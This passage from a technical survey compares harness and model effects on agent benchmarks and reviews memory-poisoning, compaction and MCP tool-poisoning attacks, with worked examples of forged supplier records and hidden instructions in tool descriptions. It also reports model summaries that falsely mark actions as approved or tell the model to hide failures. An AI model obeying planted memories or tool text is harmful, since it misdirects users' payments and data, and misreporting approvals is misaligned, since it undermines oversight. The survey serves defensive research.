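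Four scores from Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026), in *ShellBench*, show how this works. They are the percentages of everyday assistant tasks that two leading models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, completed in each company's coding harness:

| | Codex | Claude Code | Model average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.7 | 55.4 | 60.05 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 60.0 | 63.0 | 61.5 |
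| Harness average | 62.35 | 59.2 | 60.775 |

The model averages are 0.725 points from the overall average of 60.775, and the harness averages are 1.575 points from it. If these effects simply added together, Astra in Codex would score 60.775 − 0.725 + 1.575 = 61.625. It scored 64.7, so the interaction is 3.075 points. The interaction is the same size in the other three cells, with alternating signs. The squares are about 0.53 for the model, 2.48 for the harness and 9.46 for the interaction, or 4%, 20% and 76% of their total.

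Neither average is much use for choosing an agent, because the ranking of the models reverses between harnesses. Astra leads by 4.7 points in Codex but trails by 7.6 in Claude Code. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because each model-harness pair's scores had a standard deviation of only 1 to 2.5 points over three attempts.

But this example was chosen because its interaction is so large. The full study tested twelve models and five harnesses on 100 tasks, such as picking a restaurant from conflicting messages and saved web pages, for a total of 53,100 runs. Eleven models ran in all five harnesses. The table below shows how the shares change depending on which models are included. Koc and colleagues calculated the first two rows, and the last two apply the same arithmetic to their published scores. The interaction column also includes some random noise.

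| Scores included | Model | Harness | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven models, five harnesses | 95.7% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| Five highest-scoring models, five harnesses | 65.6% | 16.5% | 17.9% |
| Three highest-scoring models, five harnesses | 2% | 55% | 43% |
| Astra and Fable, Codex and Claude Code | 4% | 20% | 76% |

### Whether the harness matters more than the model

In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues argued that on long tasks, among models of similar ability, the harness often affects an agent's performance more than the model does. Part of their evidence came from a public leaderboard for software repair, where the six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in a standard harness. Moving one of them, Claude Opus 4.5, to Claude Code raised its score by 9.5 points.

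Leaderboard entries differ in many ways at once, so Zhang and colleagues also ran a controlled test with three models and three harnesses on 100 coding tasks. The simplest harness had no way to compress a long history, retry a failed tool call or check the model's work. The second compressed the history and retried failed calls, and the third added regular self-checks and could return to an earlier state. Switching harnesses changed each model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while switching models within a harness changed the score by 2.5 to 5 points. On average, the variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the variance between models.

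Koc and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in November. Their averages ranged from 18.8% to 62.5% across models, but only from 42.9% to 45.2% across harnesses.

The two studies disagree mostly because of what they compared. Zhang and colleagues picked three models that a leaderboard placed close together, and compared a deliberately bare harness with two improved versions of it. Koc and colleagues included small, cheap models alongside the leaders and compared five finished products. A study can make the model's share of the variation in results large by choosing models that differ widely, and can do the same for the harness.

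The table's third row supports Zhang and colleagues' narrower claim. Among the three leading models, whose averages are only 1.1 points apart, the model accounts for almost none of the variation. However, comparing only models with similar averages guarantees that the model's share of the variation will be small. Much of the harness's share in that row also comes from Anthropic's Claude Code, in which two OpenAI models did poorly. The averages for the other four harnesses were within about 3 points of each other.

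The ratio of 7.8 also needs careful interpretation because, as Wang and colleagues proved, both averages in a ratio of this kind include the interaction between harness and model. In the four-score example, the average variance is 2.48 + 9.46 = 11.94 between harnesses and 0.53 + 9.46 = 9.99 between models. The ratio is only 1.2, although the harness effect alone is nearly five times the model effect. Reporting the harness, model and interaction shares separately avoids this problem. Zhang and colleagues also counted six out of nine possible reversals in the ranking of two models, but three of the six depend on a half-point gap, which is one success in 200 attempts.

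Koc and colleagues have a stake in the result. Koc works for the OpenClaw Foundation, and several coauthors maintain OpenClaw, the harness that finished first. It beat the runner-up, Pi, by 0.01 points and dropped to fourth when the team rescored the work without the criteria for naming sources and avoiding outdated information. The ranking therefore means little. The narrow spread in scores is more credible, since people promoting a harness would gain more from showing that the choice of harness matters.

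Two other large comparisons also found modest average harness effects, with big exceptions. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, tested eight models on 54 benchmarks and found that the range of model effects was 5.2 times the range of harness effects. Their models ranged from very small ones to the leading models of early 2026, which again makes the model's effect look larger relative to the harness's. Each model ran in only two harnesses, a shared one called Terminus-2 and its own developer's.

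The same team then ran newer models on 82 especially hard tasks. GPT-5.5 solved 28.0% of them in Codex but 19.5% in Terminus-2, slightly below the 20.7% that Claude Opus 4.8 solved in Claude Code. Terminus-2 gives the model a command line but no built-in image or web tools, so part of the gap between GPT-5.5's two scores comes from the tools it had available.

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 general office and programming tasks. For nine of the models, the gap between the best and worst harness was 5.0 to 9.5 points. For the tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, it was 39.2 points, from 65.1 in OpenCode to 25.9 in Goose. The paper traced some of Qwen's failures to tools that the model could not use properly in a particular harness. No harness was best for all ten models. Each combination was run only once, so the smaller gaps are hard to interpret, but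 random variation could hardly explain a gap of 39 points.

Averages can also hide opposite effects. In *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), which covers 66 combinations, Claude beat GPT on a set of command-line tasks in one harness and lost to it in three others, by as much as 30 points. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports that the model Kimi, run in Codex, did worse than expected on one benchmark and better than expected on another, so the two deviations could cancel in a combined score. Someone choosing an agent learns more from testing the exact combination on their own kind of work than from a ranking of models or harnesses.

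### Comparing a harness swap with a rerun

An agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next with nothing changed, because the model samples its output. A difference in results between two harnesses is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much results vary across repeated runs of the same agent.

In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (October 2026), Liu and Han compared the effect of changing an agent's harness with the effect of rerunning the same agent unchanged. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that gives the model only a command line, on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. On the 45 hardest tasks, a rerun changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, as did a change of harness, while a change of model changed 26%. Agents also edited nearly the same files after a change of harness as after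 a rerun.

There were clear exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode finished 8 to 9 points behind the other two harnesses on a larger set of 445 tasks, probably because of a limit on the length of each response. Claude Code prompted the model to continue after a response hit its limit, but OpenCode did not, and 33 of the 34 OpenCode attempts that ended at the limit failed. Raising the limit on the affected tasks increased successes from 86 to 99 out of 146, which is consistent with this explanation but could be due to chance. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode finished 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks, so which harness does better can depend on the model.

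These results cast doubt on many claims of smaller harness effects. With 45 tasks, a study would detect a real difference of 13 points only about half the time. With 445 tasks, it would detect a difference of about 5 points four times out of five. In the second run on the larger set, mini-SWE-agent scored a statistically significant 3.4 points below OpenCode, but the first run had shown almost no gap. The second run alone would have looked like evidence of a harness effect.

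Liu and Han compared harnesses that people already use, and even a minimal one like mini-SWE-agent has had time to mature. They found that the choice among such harnesses usually has little effect on the success rate. This doesn't refute Zhang and colleagues' controlled test, in which one harness lacked basic recovery features.

Wang and colleagues measured the role of chance by running five openly released models in five harnesses, three times each, on 107 medical tasks. Averaged over four kinds of work, the model accounted for 58% of the variation in scores, the harness for 12%, the interaction between the two for 12%, and differences between repeated runs for 18%. On questions about long patient histories, the harness and the interaction together accounted for 40%.

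*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three models in three harnesses on 642 coding tasks. The model explained 2.7% of the variation in whether attempts succeeded, nine times as much as the harness, which explained 0.3%. Both figures are low because the calculation counts each attempt separately, so task difficulty and chance account for nearly all the variation. The figures are therefore not comparable with shares calculated from average scores.

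The harness affects how an agent works more than how often it succeeds. In Liu and Han's tests, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest for one model, without a detectable gain in successes. Koc and colleagues found that agents in Claude Code made 59% more tool calls and read 61% more file text than the same models did on average across harnesses. Two agents with equal scores may therefore read different material and take different actions, and an agent that reads more files has more chances to encounter hostile instructions.

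### Safety scores in different harnesses

A harness could leave success rates alone and still make an agent less safe. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested this with 60,112 scored answers from six models of February 2026. The questions covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with the user's stated opinion) and whether the model refused the right requests. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds:

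- In ReAct, the model could reason in steps and use simple tools such as a calculator.
- In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticized the first answer, and the first copy could revise it once.
- In map-reduce, the model divided the question into parts, answered each part separately and then combined the answers.

Across all models and questions, the share of safe answers was 75.9% without a scaffold, 75.1% with ReAct and 75.0% with the critic. Both differences fall within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance for treating two conditions as equivalent. Map-reduce lowered the share to 68.6%, a drop of 7.3 points.

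Individual models changed more than the overall figures show. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce changed the combined score by only 0.4 points, but Claude Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points and Llama 4 gained 18.8. A company that relied on the combined score would wrongly conclude that the scaffold had no effect on either model's sycophancy.

Part of the 7.3-point drop may come from how the test measures safety. Most of the questions were multiple choice, and map-reduce usually left out the answer options when it passed parts of a question to the model. In a separate experiment, Gringras found that asking the same question in multiple-choice or open form could change measured safety by about 5 to 20 points. The drop therefore doesn't prove that the models became less safe, but it does show that a harness can change answers by withholding information from the model. In the notation of the agent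 loop, the scaffold usually removed the answer options from c(s_t).

In these tests, the models only answered questions and had no files to damage or money to send. Koc and colleagues studied newer models doing agent work. They marked a run as a safety failure if, for example, the agent disclosed a private calendar entry or recommended a duplicate payment. About 15.7% of runs failed at least one safety criterion. The model accounted for 75.5% of the variation in failure rates and the harness for 4.7%.

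Some of those failures were unfinished work. Meta's Muse Wonder Full failed a safety criterion in 10.3% of runs in Codex and 26.0% in Claude Code, but in Claude Code it left no files in 18.9% of runs. Across all the models, the gap between the best and worst harness shrank from 3.0 points to 0.5 points once Koc and colleagues excluded runs that left no files. Among ordinary harnesses, the choice of model seems to matter much more for this kind of safety than the choice of harness.

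### The reach of an edit

The makers of Codex, OpenClaw and the other products all wanted their agents to do the user's work, and they fixed many of the faults that got in the way. Comparing their products therefore shows how much good designs differ, not whether hostile edits are harmless. An attacker is looking for a bad design and needs only one that serves the attack. If the furniture maker moved its office assistant from one well-made harness to another, the assistant would probably still pay Brandt Timber's real account, but it probably wouldn't in any harness if someone changed the account number in the supplier notes.

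The **reach of an edit** is how much one change to an outer layer can alter the chance of a stated harmful action while the weights stay the same. For an edit e and a harmful action A, it is

R(e) = Pr(A | θ, S_e) − Pr(A | θ, S)

θ denotes the weights, as before. S is the agent's setup before the edit, including its harness, system prompt, memory, tools, skills and current task, and S_e is that setup after the edit. A reach of 0 means the edit doesn't change the chance of A, and a reach of 1 means A never happened before the edit and always happens after it. An edit that makes the agent safer has a negative reach.

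The earlier formula measured how altered context changes the chance of one action at one step. Reach measures what actually happens over the whole run, so it includes the effects of edits the model never sees, such as a change to the code behind the payment tool.

Suppose the furniture maker tests its assistant on Brandt Timber's invoice 100 times with the correct note and 100 times with a forged one. If the assistant never pays the wrong account in the first set and pays it 90 times in the second, the reach of the forged note is 0.9. In a benchmark of 1,000 varied office tasks, only one of which involves Brandt Timber, the same forgery could lower the average score by at most 0.1 points. Liu and Han needed 445 tasks to reliably detect a difference of 5 points, so an attack of this kind would go undetected in any of the studies above.

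An attacker also chooses which edit to make, so the relevant figure is the largest change in results that any edit available to them could cause. An average over harnesses is a poor guide to that maximum. Someone who can replace the entire harness could install any of the products in these studies, or something much worse, so the gaps between products are only a minimum estimate of how far they could move the agent's results. The studies provide no such minimum for someone who can edit only the notes.

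A single change to the harness can have a large effect even when nobody means any harm. Wang and colleagues built a harness whose features they could turn off one at a time. When they turned off the feature that summarizes old history, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's success rate on browser tasks fell from 44% to about 5%, because the history outgrew the available space in 67 of 72 runs. The same change made almost no difference on medical calculations. They had limited the space so that the feature would be needed, whereas in the ordinary products it operated in only 2% to 5% of runs.

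In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing one setting for how the agent works, with no new code, moved GPT-4o's score by up to 0.267. The experiments measured task success, so they don't show how far a harmful action could reach. They show that a single change to the harness can have a large effect in some conditions even when the harness's average effect is small.

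Reach also depends on the model and the other layers. Training can weaken the effect of some edits. With the €2,500 limit in the assistant's harness, a false note has zero reach for larger payments but could still have high reach for an invoice of €1,840.

A high reach doesn't make an attack likely, because the attacker still needs a way to make the edit. Editing a payment tool's code is usually much harder than editing the assistant's notes.

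Measuring an edit's reach takes repeated runs with and without the edit, for the same reason that harness comparisons need reruns. When the harmful action is rare, it takes many runs. If the assistant makes no wrong payments in 100 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. For a firm that pays a few hundred invoices a year, that might mean several wrong payments.

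## Memory stores: how a stored entry changes later actions

A false supplier note does no harm until the harness copies it into the context window. How likely that is depends on what prompts the agent to save an entry, what form the entry takes and how the harness retrieves it.

### How an entry gets into memory and back out

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four events that lead an agent to write to long-term memory:

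- Someone tells it to remember something.
- It reads material that fits a standing rule in its system prompt, such as a rule to save anything important.
- A session ends or grows too long, and the agent condenses it.
- It finishes a task and turns the steps into a reusable procedure.

The model chooses what to save to memory unless someone dictates the text. Its instructions for choosing are often vague, and the harness typically stores the entry without checking it.

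Memory systems also differ in what they store. Mem0 has a language model extract facts from the session, A-MEM writes notes and links them to related ones, and Graphiti builds a network of entities and their relations. This rewriting can remove a hostile message. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, planted one in a tool's output and checked whether five memory systems stored it. Some form of the message reached memory in 61% of runs with Mem0 and in 98% to 99% with the other four.

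Many systems find entries again by similarity search. A program converts each entry into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and does the same with the user's request. For a request q and an entry m, a common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

sim(q, m) = (q · m) / (|q| |m|)

The harness adds the highest-scoring entries to the context. For a request to pay Brandt Timber's invoice, a note about the company's bank account would score high and a note about office holidays would score low. The score depends on what an entry is about, not on whether it is true or who wrote it.

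Other agents skip the search and load a fixed memory file at the start of every session. MemoryOS, the main system in *InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), combines both methods by including all recent exchanges automatically and searching older ones by topic.

The way an agent saves and loads memories can greatly affect whether hostile content changes its later actions. Dash and colleagues ran two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, on the same openly released model. Hermes loads its memory into the system prompt when a session starts, while OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the model calls a search tool. Hermes also saves more freely, and it stored hostile content in 67% of cases, compared with 34% for OpenClaw. Once stored, the content affected a later session 65% of the time in Hermes and 17% of the time in OpenClaw. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and then averaging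 gives an overall success rate of about 43% against Hermes and 5% against OpenClaw. The weights were identical, so this gap came from the software around the model, although it might be larger or smaller with another model.

### Facts, past episodes and standing instructions

The furniture maker's assistant might save three kinds of entry about its suppliers: facts ("Brandt Timber's account ends in 4471"), past episodes ("In March, an invoice had the wrong total, and the bookkeeper corrected it before payment"), and standing instructions ("Send a copy of every invoice to the accountant"). A false fact causes harm in tasks that rely on it, and a false episode gives the model a bad precedent. A false instruction can affect far more tasks, including ones unrelated to its source.

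An agent can also turn information into a rule. *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an expense record names Northstar Travel as the company to be reimbursed. An imported note tells the agent to use Harbor Clearing in future summaries, and the agent saves this as a default rule. Someone then deletes the note, but the agent still names Harbor Clearing when the user later asks for a routine summary. The writer of the note was entitled to supply information but not to set rules for the agent.

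When a memory system merges and rewrites its entries, the new entries often seem to carry more authority than their sources justify. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports this problem in 48 of 49 tested combinations of model and memory system.

False facts are harder to spot than false instructions because they contain no command. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) wrote each hostile message in two versions, one as a command and the other as a false fact or polite request. A ChatGPT model asked to look for prompt injection flagged 85% of the commands and 6% of the other versions. The forger of the Brandt Timber invoices could have left out the hidden command and announced a change of bank.

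### Summaries that the next context trusts

A long task can fill the context window before the agent finishes. The harness then asks the model to summarize its progress, drops most of the history and continues from the summary, a process called compaction. Chu (2026) points out in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* that the model reads the summary as its own notes, and that often no person has seen it. The original history may have marked an email as outside material, but Dash and colleagues found that compaction instructions typically don't tell the model to separate trusted sources from untrusted ones. Their attacks on compaction placed a hostile entry in memory in 45% of cases with OpenClaw and 85% with Hermes.

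Compaction can also remove instructions that protect the user. ConPACT, a test introduced in *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), measures whether the user's constraints survive compaction. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the summaries kept 17% of them on average. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that in real user sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone six times more often than descriptions of what to build. *Governance Decay* (2026) studies an attack that steers the summary to leave out a legitimate safety rule.

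The office assistant's €2,500 limit would still apply after compaction, because the harness supplies the system prompt again and enforces the limit in its own settings. But suppose the bookkeeper had typed, "Don't pay Brandt Timber until I've called them." That instruction might exist only in the conversation, and if the summary left it out, the assistant would have no reason to wait.

A summary may even describe an action as permitted when it is not. Chu tested two small openly released models on invented office and coding tasks, with no attacker involved. Between 0.1% and 1.3% of the summaries described an action as approved or allowed when the record showed otherwise. In one case, a manager had approved a change and then withdrawn the approval, but the summary still described the change as approved. When Chu restarted the agents from the moment of compaction with neutral text in place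 of each false approval, unauthorized actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs. The size of the effect is uncertain, because Chu chose the combined analysis after seeing the data and a later set of runs showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 in 48.

According to Chu, OpenAI found a related problem in larger models, whose summaries sometimes contained instructions to hide failures or invent missing data. Such instructions appeared in 2.15% of one model's summaries during training and 0.27% of another's.

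### One false supplier record over many tasks

An ordinary prompt injection works only while the hostile text is in the context window. But once the assistant has saved the forged account number, the false record remains even if the firm deletes the email and blocks the sender. Tian and colleagues note that repairing a compromised tool likewise doesn't remove the entries it planted.

Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) explain in *Always-On Agents* why lasting memory undermines a common way of thinking about safety. If an agent forgets everything between tasks, its designer can mostly rely on checking that the current prompt is clean and the current tool calls are authorized. An assistant with lasting memory can pass both checks and still pay the wrong account.

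A simple sum shows how the risk builds up. Let r be the chance that a task retrieves the false record and n the number of tasks before someone reviews the assistant's notes. The expected number of exposures is

E = r × n

For illustration, suppose the assistant does 50 tasks a week, the bookkeeper reviews its notes every 12 weeks, and 1% of tasks retrieve the Brandt Timber record. Then n is 600 and E is 6. If three of those six tasks are questions about deliveries and the other three are monthly invoices for €1,840, the forger could receive €5,520. A review every four weeks would reduce E to 2 and the likely loss to one invoice.

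A standing instruction could have a much higher r. If the forger had planted a rule to copy an outside address on all outgoing mail, and 30% of tasks involved sending mail, E would be 180 over the same 12 weeks.

The sum treats r as constant, but it can change. Yang and colleagues ran agents through up to 60 sessions after planting a hostile message. In four of the five memory systems, the message affected a smaller share of tasks after about 30 sessions than in the first ten. With Letta, the share stayed around 15%.

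The agent can also copy a false entry into new ones. After paying the forged account, the office assistant would save a record of the payment, which could make the next wrong payment look routine. Yang and colleagues saw hostile content spread to other entries in all five systems. In A-MEM, about 40% of the later tasks that retrieved hostile content drew on at least one entry the system had written or altered after the original. Deleting the original entry may therefore not remove all the hostile content.

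### What the experiments found

Early attacks required a lot of access. In AgentPoison, published in 2024, the attacker edited the agent's memory or knowledge base directly. In MINJA, from *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025), the attacker planted records through ordinary queries, but had to be a user of an agent that shared its memory among all its users.

Later attackers often needed only to get the agent to read a document or an email. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) used a document to plant false memories about the user in six leading models of spring 2026. The table compares several of these studies. Its figures for MINJA are the original results as summarized by Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*.

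| Study | Attacker's access | Memory before the attack | Hostile entry stored | Effect on later tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* | Ordinary queries to a shared agent | Little or nothing | Over 95% | Over 70% on most datasets |
| Tian and colleagues | One interaction, plus the model's weights | Conversations on 19 subjects | Not given separately | 35.6% of queries on the target topic with MemoryOS |
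| Torres and colleagues | An email or calendar invitation | Five days of simulated office work | About 98% | About 60% on tasks the attacker had targeted |
| Pulipaka and colleagues, memories meant to change an agent's actions | A document the user shares | Harmless memories | 6.5% to 97%, depending on the model | 3% to 66% of related tasks; 0% to 5% of unrelated ones |
| Yang and colleagues, with earlier conversations | One tool result | About 50 conversations | 48% to 100% | 0% to 5.3% of all later tasks |

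The last column looks inconsistent mainly because the studies counted different tasks. Torres and colleagues asked for the kind of task that the hostile entry was designed to affect, while Yang and colleagues counted every later task. A false supplier record might score high on the first measure because it redirects most payments to Brandt Timber, but low on the second because it affects only 1% of the assistant's work.

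Torres and colleagues used the setup closest to the furniture maker's. Their agents handled mail and calendars. In one example, an attacker's email claimed that a colleague's address had changed, and the agent saved the new address and later sent mail there. The researchers tested 16 scenarios, five times each, on five memory systems and four models. ExpeL, which stores past attempts at tasks as examples to learn from, had the lowest rates of harmful action, between 28% and 63%, apparently because examples influenced the models less than stated facts did.

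Training made a large difference in tests by Pulipaka and colleagues. When the models controlled their own memory and the planted memory was meant to change an agent's actions, GPT-5.5 saved it in 91.5% of cases, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 often explicitly refused and saved it in only 6.5%. But when the researchers put such a memory in the context for a related task, Sonnet acted on it 60% of the time. A model that reliably rejects suspicious requests to remember something may still act on an entry already in its memory. The harness also mattered, since GPT-5.5 saved fewer hostile memories when the researchers gave it documents and memory tools in the formats used for Claude or Gemini.

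Keeping weights secret would help against the attack by Tian and colleagues, who used the model's weights to prepare the hostile text. Text prepared on Qwen and Mistral models had no effect on a Llama model. But text prepared on two small Qwen models succeeded in 64.2% of the cases where it was retrieved by a larger Qwen model that wasn't used in the preparation. A firm that privately adapts an openly released model may therefore gain little protection from keeping its version secret.

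These attacks can be difficult to notice. Wang and colleagues ran 288 cases on four combinations of agent and model. When an agent had retained a false rule from outside material, it followed the rule in 59% to 76% of later decisions, depending on the combination. On average, in 56% of cases the agent made the choice the attacker wanted, completed the user's task and showed no sign of anything unusual, so checking only whether the task was completed would not reveal the attack.

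### Companies planting recommendations

Microsoft (2026) reported in February that ordinary businesses were already trying to influence the memories of AI assistants. Its researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts that attempted this, from 31 companies in 14 industries. Many were behind buttons offering to summarize a page with AI. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, which asked for a summary and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future.

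The request arrived as if the user had typed it, so a harness that ranks the user's words above outside documents would rank it as the user's words. The companies included financial and health service providers and one security vendor. Free software made the buttons easy to add to a website.

Microsoft counted attempts but did not report how many assistants saved the recommendations or how many users acted on them. It did report that success varied between assistants and over time, and that some previously reported behaviors no longer worked. The report is still good evidence that outsiders will try to write to an agent's memory when doing so takes little effort and might bring in business. It is weaker evidence about fraud, because a company seeking recommendations has different aims from someone forging invoices.

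### Near-empty memories and unrealistic access

Laboratory attacks may succeed because the agent's memory contains little except the attacker's entry. Sunil and colleagues found strong support for this when they retested the MINJA attack on an agent for hospital records, trying to make it look up the wrong patient. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on a small Llama model. With six legitimate entries already in memory, two of them about the targeted patient, the success rates fell to about 7% and 0%.

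That study used only one pair of patients. Its agent retrieved at most three entries in these runs, chosen by similar spelling rather than similar meaning. Yang and colleagues tested more broadly, giving agents about 50 earlier conversations before the attack. All five memory systems then retrieved the hostile content less often than without those conversations. With Letta, the hostile content no longer affected any later task. With Memora, it affected only 5.3% of later tasks, but these were spread over 56 of 124 runs, or about 2.5 tasks in each affected run. High attack success rates on near-empty memories are therefore a poor guide to an assistant that has been working for months, but earlier conversations do not reliably prevent the attack.

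A full memory also offers less protection against the specific change the forger wanted. In the hospital study, correct entries about the patient remained in memory and competed with the false ones. But if the office assistant overwrites Brandt Timber's account number, no correct entry is left. If it adds a second entry instead, the next search will probably return both, and the model could detect the conflict.

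The objection about access is valid for AgentPoison and for the work of Tian and colleagues. It also applies in part to the work of Wang and colleagues, whose test asked the agent to adopt a working convention when it encountered the hostile material, and whose success rates exclude cases where the agent didn't retain the rule. It is much weaker against the work of Torres and colleagues, whose attacker could only send messages, which any stranger can do if an assistant reads mail.

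Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some of their attacks on the public websites of real assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts. These figures don't give a typical success rate, because the researchers had picked attacks that had already worked in the laboratory. The figures also measure only whether the assistants saved the memory.

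## Tool registries: what the agent can do and what it is told about it

A forged supplier note can cause a payment only through the assistant's payment tool, and the model chooses which tool to use by reading descriptions that someone else wrote. Anyone who controls an agent's tool registry can therefore change both what the agent can do and how the model understands those actions.

### How an agent finds and calls a tool

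Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, a program called a server offers the tools, and a part of the harness called the client communicates with it. Some servers run on the user's computer, while others run on another company's machines and are reached over the internet.

Suppose the furniture maker's bank runs a remote server. Paying an invoice then takes four steps:

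1. The client sends a request called tools/list. The server replies with the name, description and input schema of each tool. The payment tool might have the description "Pay a supplier's invoice from the company account" and require an account number, an amount in euros and a reference.
2. The harness copies this text into the context window.
3. The model outputs the tool's name and a value for each input. The client sends these to the server in what the Model Context Protocol calls a tools/call request.
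4. The server runs its code and returns a result, such as "Payment of €1,840 sent", which the harness adds to the context.

The server's text reaches the model through the tool's description, the notes on each input and the tool's result. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) examined eleven frameworks for building agents and found that all of them pass descriptions to the model without checking the content. The protocol sets no limit on a description's length or subject. The model normally doesn't see the tool's code, so it can't check whether the code matches the description.

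### The public catalog of servers

An agent's tool registry lists only the tools that agent may call. The official MCP Registry, by contrast, is a public catalog where developers publish servers for other people's software to find. The Model Context Protocol project launched it in preview in September 2025. Publishers supply the information about their own servers, users can report malicious ones, and the maintainers can remove them. Companies can also build their own catalogs from the MCP Registry's data.

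The catalog offers some protection against impersonation because the Model Context Protocol project verifies publishers' names using internet domain records. According to the project's *Frequently Asked Questions*, nobody can change the entry for a published version, so a publisher has to submit a new version to make changes.

But these entries leave out the tool definitions, the text that most affects the model's behavior. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, downloaded the whole catalog in August 2026 and found 21,643 servers with 72,606 version records. None of the records contained tool definitions, because the catalog's format has no place for them. A deployer can look up who published a server and where to get it, but has to connect to the server or read its code to find out what the model will be told.

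### Actions, descriptions and authority

Changing the list of tools changes what the assistant can do. If the furniture maker removes the payment tool, the assistant can still read Brandt Timber's invoice and compare account numbers, but it can only report that the invoice is due. The forged supplier note then can't make it send a wrong payment. If the firm adds a tool for changing payment details at the bank, a hidden instruction in an email could target that tool too.

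Changing a tool's description can change how the model uses the tool, even if the tool's code stays the same. Suppose the bank's software reads amounts in euros, and someone edits the input's description to say "amount in cents". The model correctly converts €1,840 to 184,000, which the bank's software reads as €184,000. The €2,500 limit in the harness would block that payment. But if someone added a sentence to the description saying that the account number on an invoice replaces the one on file, the model might send €1,840 to a forger, and the payment would be under the limit.

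Each call also carries authority, meaning the account, key or payment right that the server uses to act. The furniture maker could give the payment tool either a key that can pay only suppliers the bank already knows or the owner's full login. If the model requests a payment to the forger's account, the bank refuses it with the restricted key and makes it with the full login, even though the weights, context and request are the same.

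Problems with authority seem uncommon in public servers, but they can be serious. Kraishan scanned the code of 14,353 servers and checked a sample of the results by hand. After correcting for false alarms, Kraishan estimated that about 0.5% of servers forwarded a caller's credential to another service, whose records would then attribute the server's actions to the caller. Another 0.2% had excessively broad permissions. These estimates are low because they don't include problems the scanner missed. The protocol's authentication rules are also still changing, and Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, warns that older servers may not have kept up.

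### How tools go wrong

A misleading description may be an honest mistake, like the confusion between euros and cents. Security researchers call it tool poisoning when an attacker puts instructions for the model in the description. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalog of threats to the protocol, notes that these instructions can be invisible in the interface a person uses to review the tool. They can also push the model to choose the attacker's tool over a legitimate one.

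Hostile output is indirect prompt injection that arrives in the result of a tool call, often from a server that hasn't been compromised. A compromised server, by contrast, runs code that does something the tool's description doesn't mention, such as sending a copy of each paid invoice to a competitor.

A tool can also pass a fair review and become harmful afterward, which is known as a rug pull.

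### Why approval does not bind a remote service

If the furniture maker installs a server on its own computer, it can keep the copy it reviewed and refuse updates. If the server is remote, the firm stores only an address, and the provider can replace the code on its own machines without sending the firm anything. A contract may legally bind the provider, and a bank has good reasons to honor one. But the approval only records how the service behaved during the review.

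A client could save each tool's description and compare it with the current one every time it connects. This would reveal changes to the description, but not changes to the code if the description stayed the same. None of the frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli examined makes even this comparison.

The Model Context Protocol relies on servers to notify clients when their tool lists change. The 2025 specification says only that servers "should" send these notices, and under a later draft they send them only to clients that have subscribed. Someone running a hostile server can withhold them. The July 2026 revision also says that tool lists no longer vary by connection. A server that follows this rule can't show one list to a reviewer's connection and another to a customer's, but an attacker has no reason to follow it.

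Public servers change often. Of the 8,900 servers in Kraishan's census with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their catalog description, software packages or internet address between versions. Among those that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days, so a review done on the day of publication could be out of date the same day. For 40.6% of the 8,900, something changed while every identifier stayed the same. Most of these servers had only rewritten their catalog descriptions. The more worrying cases are the 370 that moved their remote service to a different host under the same name. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the catalog nor a client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

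These figures cover only what publishers list in the catalog. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), which tracked catalog descriptions for 89 days, points out that researchers haven't measured how often live tools need to be rechecked.

### Tests of misleading descriptions

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) was the first large test of tool poisoning. It added poisoned tools to 353 real ones from 45 public servers and ran 1,348 attacks on 20 model configurations. In one attack, the user asked the agent to email a colleague, but the description of an unrelated tool included an instruction to change the recipient to another address for "secure routing". The attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average and 72.8% with OpenAI's o1-mini.

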